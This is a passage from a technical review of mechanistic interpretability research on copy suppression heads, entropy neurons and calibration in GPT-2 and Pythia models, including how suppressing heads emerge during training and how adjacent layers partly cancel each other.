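This reversal could depend on whether common tokens are leading or competing with the leading token. On ordinary text, common tokens often lead, so lowering them flattens the distribution. During a repeat, the token to copy leads and common words may be its main rivals, so lowering them sharpens the distribution. Stolfo and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that different mechanisms may balance each other, but they observed the two neurons in different models. Testing whether the mechanisms balance would require clipping both types of neuron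 in the same model.

### Entropy across the last layers

Lad and colleagues calculated entropy by applying the logit lens after every layer, and found that it rose in the last layers of some Pythia models, meaning that the predictions became less certain. In their account, suppression neurons could cause such a rise by lowering the top token's probability.

Entropy neurons and negative heads could also contribute to the rise, and part of it could come from the logit lens itself. Ablating the last layer's suppression neurons while holding the normalisation scale σ fixed would show how much of the rise comes from the logits they lower. Repeating the ablation while letting σ change would also include their effect through normalisation.

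A rise in entropy also doesn't show that calibration improved. Showing that would require a calibration curve after each layer, based on that layer's own predictions. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) studies intermediate layers and calibration in eight model families, but its aim is to find a confidence score that matches the probability that the final layer's answer to a multiple-choice question is correct. Such a score could help a user decide when to trust the model, but it wouldn't show whether the last layers had corrected an overconfident prediction.

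Some recent work on calibration is about the confidence a model states in its answer, which can differ from its next-token probabilities. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained models to report better-calibrated confidence as a number and used the logit lens to inspect the state that produces it. After training, the internal readout for wrong answers with low confidence shifted from high numbers towards low ones, which made it more accurate. The paper didn't trace this change to suppression heads, so the result isn't evidence about them.

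*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) rescales the outputs of attention heads in proportion to internal evidence that a confident answer is wrong. This targeting is meant to avoid reducing confidence in correct answers, which general adjustments also do. The break-even calculation raises the same concern for next-token predictions, because subtracting 2 from every leading token's logit would worsen predictions wherever the model's confidence was justified.

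### Changing, improving and existing to improve

Showing that a component changes a model's confidence is usually easier than showing that it improves calibration. Removing the normal activity of L10H7 or neuron 11.2378 changes the entropy of the model's output. Fixing an activation by hand, as Gurnee and colleagues did, shows what a neuron can do but not what it normally does.

To show that a component improves calibration, one has to compare the model's calibration with and without it on text not used to select it. The loss pattern for neuron 11.2378 is not enough, because anything that makes a model less confident in its top token will increase the loss when that token is right and usually reduce it when the token is wrong. A neuron that left the model badly underconfident would produce the same pattern. One also has to add up the gains and losses over ordinary text and check whether the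 calibration curve moves closer to the diagonal.

L10H7's direct effect reduces the average loss, but this could be because the head corrects the model's general level of confidence or because it picks out the particular words that are wrong. One way to separate these explanations is to ablate the head and then divide all the logits by a single number, chosen on separate text to minimise the loss. If this reverses most of the increase in loss from the ablation, the head mainly corrects general overconfidence. If it doesn't, the head's choice of tokens matters, since no single rescaling can put "war" ahead of "love". The same test would be useful for entropy neurons, which could do better than a single number by flattening some predictions more than others.

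The claim that a component exists because it improves calibration is about training. McDougall and colleagues say that negative heads could form because of early copying, and that their effect on overconfidence may be incidental. For entropy neurons, the main indirect evidence is their large weights. Training would have shrunk these weights if they did nothing to reduce the loss, so the neurons are probably useful. But large weights don't show whether the benefit comes from calibration, or what the neuron did when it first formed.

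## Checking other models and the course of training

OpenAI released only the finished weights of GPT-2 Small, so researchers can study L10H7's behavior but not how it developed during training. The Pythia models are more useful for studying that development because their developers published 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) for each one. Unlike GPT-2, the Pythia models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices and used no dropout in training. Both differences might matter for suppression.

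### GPT-2 Medium and Pythia

The clearest match for L10H7 outside GPT-2 Small is in GPT-2 Medium. McDougall and colleagues ran the attention test on every head in that model, and it picked out two of the three most negative IOI heads. This is good evidence that negative heads can be identified from the weights alone, but GPT-2 Medium is an easy case because it is a larger version of the same model and also ties its embeddings.

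In Pythia, McDougall and colleagues report a weaker form of copy suppression, based on how much each head lowers the copied token on IOI and on repeated random tokens. These scores show that some Pythia heads lower tokens that other heads are copying, but not that the heads attend to those tokens because the model is predicting them. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanistic account of copy suppression in other models.

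An untied model such as Pythia should be easier to test in one respect. It uses different vectors for reading a word and for predicting it, so a head that merely matches identical words is less likely to score well on the attention test.

### Heads that lower the repeated name

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed the IOI circuit through 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training. Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of every size that learned the task. Copy suppression heads appeared on the same timescale, but at varying speeds and with varying strength.

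Individual heads didn't always keep their roles. In Pythia 160M, L4H6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, yet the model's performance on the task held steady. A head that suppresses tokens in the final model may therefore have taken over from another head.

Tigges and colleagues found copy suppression heads in Pythia that raise the IOI score by suppressing the repeated name, "John". L10H7 in GPT-2 Small lowers the score because it suppresses "Mary". According to Tigges and colleagues, the difference arises because earlier layers in Pythia already predict both names, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often.

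Softmax attention makes this plausible. "Mary" occurs once in the sentence and "John" twice. If all three positions have the same attention score, "John" gets twice as much attention as "Mary", so a head that lowers each name's logit in proportion to its attention lowers "John" twice as much. The two logits fall equally when the score for "Mary" is higher by ln 2, or 0.69. In GPT-2 Small, the name movers presumably raise that difference well above 0.69 before L10H7 acts. The same mechanism could help in one model and hurt in another, depending on how strongly earlier layers already predict "Mary".

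It is less certain that the Pythia heads perform copy suppression. Tigges and colleagues counted a head if it scored above 10% on the copy suppression-preserving ablation. By the square rule, a score of 10% leaves an error about 95% as large as the head's whole effect. Many heads in GPT-2 Small score above 50%. The reported figure for how much of the task these heads explain, over 70%, also includes the contribution of the name movers.

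Tigges and colleagues describe including only heads whose ablation reduced the logit difference. A head that lowers the correct name's logit, as L10H7 does, would fail this condition, so their results don't show that Pythia lacks such heads.

### Three theories of why the heads form

McDougall and colleagues offer three speculative theories of why negative heads form, each with a test. They caution that a head may form for one reason and end up reducing the loss mainly in another way.

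One theory is that negative heads reduce overconfidence. Once a token's probability is close to 1, raising its logit further barely lowers the loss if the token comes next, but increases the loss much more if it doesn't. As in the break-even calculation, this is a problem only when the probability exceeds the true frequency. The proposed test is to find the texts where the head reduces the loss most at checkpoints where it is just forming. If the theory is right, the model should have been giving the wrong token a very high probability in those texts.

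Alternatively, early heads may learn to repeat words indiscriminately, and negative heads may form to correct the resulting mistakes. If so, negative heads should appear at about the same time as copying.

The remaining theory depends on tied embeddings, which make a model tend to predict that each token will repeat. Negative heads might form to cancel this tendency. If so, they should attend mostly to the current token early in training. The theory can't explain negative heads in Pythia, which doesn't tie its embeddings. But it might explain why the strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's retrained GPT-2 models, which all tie theirs.

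L10H7 hardly suppresses function words, but this doesn't help to choose between the theories. Function words have short unembedding vectors, which fits both the overconfidence and the tied-embedding theories, and there is no reason to copy them, which fits the naive copying theory.

### A temporary preference for the wrong name

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin tested successive Pythia checkpoints on the IOI task. They measured accuracy as the share of prompts where the right name scored higher than the repeated one, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy began near 50%, fell well below it and then rose to almost 100%.

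Pythia 160M's accuracy fell to its lowest point, 31.7%, at step 2000, after about 4 billion tokens. The lowest accuracy was 29.3% for the 410M model and 36.3% for the 1B model. The same drop occurred with new names and new sentences, and in nine further runs of the 160M model with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, where the lowest accuracy averaged 27.7%.

The model was still improving in general during this period. Its loss on ordinary text fell from 3.73 to 2.68 between steps 1000 and 10,000. It also wasn't confident in the wrong name. At the low point, it gave "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and on 98.7% of the prompts its most likely next token was neither name.

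Dahiya and Blondin traced the error to the second "John". When they replaced the residual stream at that position in layers 3 to 5 with random vectors of the same length, the logit difference rose by 0.92 at the low point but fell by 4.13 at the end of training. The information stored there therefore hurts the model's answer early in training, but the correct answer later depends on it.

### Copying heads do harm first

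Dahiya and Blondin then looked for heads that copy the repeated name. In Pythia 160M, which has 144 heads, replacing any one of 21 heads improved the prediction of "Mary" on a set of selection prompts. They chose this group before measuring its combined effect on other prompts.

Ordinary resample ablation would have made the result hard to interpret. If the replacement output came from a sentence about Alice, it might lower the score of "John" only by bringing in a signal for "Alice". They avoided this with a control-mean replacement:

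1. Collect prompts in which no name repeats, with many different names in both orders.
2. Average each selected head's output at the last position over these prompts, which gives one fixed vector per head.
3. Take prompts with a repeated name, using different names and sentence templates, and replace the heads' outputs with these vectors.
4. Let the rest of the model run normally.

The averages keep the part of the heads' output that is common to all sentences of this kind and remove most of what depends on the particular names. At the low point, the replacement raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. In another 160M model that Dahiya and Blondin trained separately, the difference rose by only 0.18. All four 95% confidence intervals were above zero.

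They also compared the selected heads with 200 groups of other heads with similar attention and output strength. In the released 160M model, none of these groups raised the logit difference by more than 0.06, while the selected heads raised it by 1.09 on the same prompts. The contrast almost disappeared in the separately trained model, where the best comparison group raised the logit difference by 0.316 and the selected heads raised it by 0.319.

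In a second intervention, Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the heads copy the name itself. They replaced only the values that the selected heads read at the first "John" with those the heads would have read from another name. In the released 160M model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.3, so the heads carry the identity of the name they read.

The harm was temporary. Later in training, replacing the same heads no longer consistently helped, and in the released 160M model the heads eventually became helpful. A head that copies the wrong name at one checkpoint can therefore be useful once the rest of the model has changed.

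### Tracing the suppressing head back

To find the main suppressing head at the end of training, Dahiya and Blondin mean-ablated each head in turn and chose the one whose removal reduced the logit difference most. This was L8H9 in the 160M model, L12H12 in the 410M model and L11H0 in the 1B model. (Head numbers mean nothing across separately trained models. L10H7 in Pythia 160M is one of the copying heads.)

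The table shows measurements of L8H9 at different points in training. The last column is the projection of the head's output onto the unembedding direction of the repeated name, so a negative value means the head lowers that name's logit.

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Projection onto "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.7% | −0.005 |
| 1000 | 2.1% | −0.016 |
| 2000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.9% | −0.034 |
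| 3000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 5000 | 69.2% | −4.59 |
| 143,000 (end) | 93.4% | −6.22 |

Nearly all of the change in attention happened between steps 2,000 and 3,000 (roughly 4 to 6 billion tokens), within the range where Tigges and colleagues saw copy suppression heads appear. The released checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, too far apart to tell exactly when the change began. The output kept growing long after the head began attending to the second "John".

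### Moving the final weights into the early model

L8H9 might be a by-product of the recovery, so Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the head could cause a recovery. They took its query, key, value and output weights and its own biases from the end of training and copied them into the same head in an early model, saved at the training step with the lowest accuracy. They left every other weight in the early model unchanged. The transplanted head computed its attention and output from the early model's residual stream.

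| Model | Logit difference at the low point | After the transplant | At the end of training | Gap closed | Gap closed by eight other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35% | −5% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 68% | 11% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 41% | 6% |

Accuracy rose to 69%, 89% and 81%. The last column is a control that transplants the final weights of eight randomly chosen heads together. It shows that importing later weights alone isn't enough. But the random choice excluded the heads that contribute most directly to the right name, which also help. In the 410M model, transplanting eight of those heads along with the suppressing head closed 88% of the gap.

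The transplant works immediately, so whatever signal the final head uses must already be present in the early model, but the early head doesn't use it. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left accuracy in the 160M model at only 36%, so it isn't a weak form of the final head.

Mean-ablating the head at the end of training lowered the logit difference by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59 in the three models, and accuracy stayed at 78% or higher. In the 410M model, the transplant added 2.58, more than the ablation removed. Later components may compensate for the ablation, or the early model may copy "John" more, which would give the head more to suppress.

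The order of events was similar in two GPT-2 Small models trained at Stanford. At step 1500, ablating the head that would later matter most lowered the logit difference by about 0.002. At the end of training, ablating it lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other. But Dahiya and Blondin picked these heads only by their effect on the logit difference, and ablating a name mover could have the same effect. They claim the full sequence of copying followed by suppression only for IOI in the three Pythia models, and leave open whether it occurs in larger models or less structured text.

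### Prediction or repetition?

A copy suppression head attends to a name because earlier layers predict it. Dahiya and Blondin's experiments do not test this condition. A head that attends to any repeated name and lowers its logit, whether or not earlier layers predict that name, could produce the same results.

One measurement suggests that L8H9 doesn't rely only on the prediction. A prediction of "John" matches both occurrences of the name, so it should attract similar attention to each. But the head gives 93% of its attention to the second "John", so the first gets at most 7%. The head might detect that the name has occurred before, or it might just favour recent words. In the 410M and 1B models, the second "John" gets 34% and 53% of the head's attention, so the first could be getting nearly as much.

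Dahiya and Blondin also replaced the output of the first MLP layer with its output on a prompt where no name repeats. Attention to the second "John" fell from 93% to 68% in the 160M model, from 34% to 16% in the 410M model and from 53% to 28% in the 1B model. The heads therefore depend partly on information from early in the model, but the test doesn't identify which information, because the replacement prompt has a different name in place of the second "John". Removing the repetition could also weaken the prediction of "John", so attention should fall under both explanations.

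L8H9 may also act indirectly. The IOI circuit contains S-inhibition heads, which attend from the last position to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name. L8H9 also attends to the second "John", so some of the 2.66 that its ablation removes could come from its influence on the name movers. Repeating the ablation with the name movers' attention held fixed would show how much.

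Three further tests would help separate copy suppression from a response to repetition.

| Test | If the head responds to predictions | If the head responds to repetition |
|---|---|---|
| A word that occurs once and that earlier layers strongly predict, as in "All's fair in love and" | Attends to the word and lowers it | Gives it little attention |
| A word that occurs twice and that earlier layers don't predict | Gives it little attention | Attends to the word and lowers it |
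| Adding the unembedding direction of "Mary" to the head's query input | Attends more to "Mary" | Shows no consistent change |

The first two tests depend on reading intermediate predictions reliably, so one should check that the logit lens works on Pythia before running them. A head could also respond to both signals, in which case words that are both repeated and predicted should produce the strongest effect.

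### What the training results mean for the theories

The results fit the naive copying theory best. In the separately trained 160M model, which has checkpoints every 50 steps around the drop, the copying heads were already doing measurable harm at step 1800, but a group of 15 suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6000.

Dahiya and Blondin also found such a drop in a much simpler setting, small transformers trained on sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of the examples, the right answer was to repeat the last symbol. In the rest, the first and last symbols were the same and the right answer was the middle one. In all ten runs, accuracy on these exceptions fell below chance before recovering. A common copying rule with a rarer exception is therefore enough to cause the drop, although they did not look for suppression heads in this experiment.

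The order of events does not show that copying causes suppression to develop. Overconfidence in a copied word can't arise before the model has learned to copy, so the overconfidence theory predicts the same order. Dahiya and Blondin say they can't explain why copying develops first. They suggest changing the training data or how copying develops during training, then measuring the effect on suppression. In two small models they trained on ordinary web text, harmful sensitivity to the repeated name appeared, but a strong preference for the right name did not follow.

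The IOI results give the overconfidence theory little support, because the average probability of "John" was only 2.4% just before the suppressing head became active. However, training adjusts a head to reduce the loss on all kinds of text, and IOI sentences are a tiny part of that text, so the head may have been correcting much more confident predictions elsewhere. Testing this requires finding, as McDougall and colleagues proposed, the ordinary texts where the newly formed head reduces the loss most.

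Suppression of repeated names can develop without tied embeddings, as it does in Pythia. The Stanford models have tied embeddings, but their IOI results can't test the tied-embedding theory either. The theory predicts that an early negative head lowers the logit of the current token, which is "to" in these sentences, but the IOI results measure only the difference between the two names' logits. Measuring how much the heads attend to the current token in early checkpoints would be more informative.

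All of this also depends on what the Pythia heads respond to. If they respond mainly to repetition, they are a related kind of head, and their development during training is weaker evidence about how L10H7 formed.

### When a layer partly cancels the one before it

Another kind of cancellation is common in newer models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and what the next layer adds. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, it averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4, whereas it would be zero or positive if layers only added new information or reinforced what was there. At −0.2, a layer cancels a fifth of what the previous layer added, if the two contributions have equal length.

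The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and layers further apart did not generally oppose each other. The effect was absent in GPT-2 and Phi, the other two families in the study, possibly because they use dropout. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cancellation was most frequent on tokens such as numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text.

Patrawala and colleagues distinguish this effect from self-repair because it happens in ordinary runs, without ablation. Copy suppression also happens in ordinary runs, but it differs mainly in what gets cancelled. L10H7 opposes the direction that raises one particular token's logit, whichever earlier layer wrote that direction. A layer that partly reverses the previous one opposes that layer's whole output, which need not favour any token.

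The two effects can also occur independently. GPT-2 Small has the best-studied copy suppression head, L10H7, but no general cancellation between adjacent layers. L10H7 is one of 12 heads in its layer and has a strong effect on only some tokens, so it would hardly change the layer's average.

Copy suppression heads and cancellation between adjacent layers also seem to develop at different times. In OLMo 7B, adjacent layers showed no consistent cancellation 5% of the way through training, but it had begun to appear by about 500 billion tokens. In Pythia, copy suppression heads appeared within the first 8 billion tokens, and training ended at 300 billion. The comparison is between different model families, so it is only suggestive.

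When a late component opposes the previous layer's output, its dot products with the unembedding directions show whether it is suppressing tokens. A token suppressor should have clearly negative values for particular tokens, but layers can cancel each other's output without this pattern.
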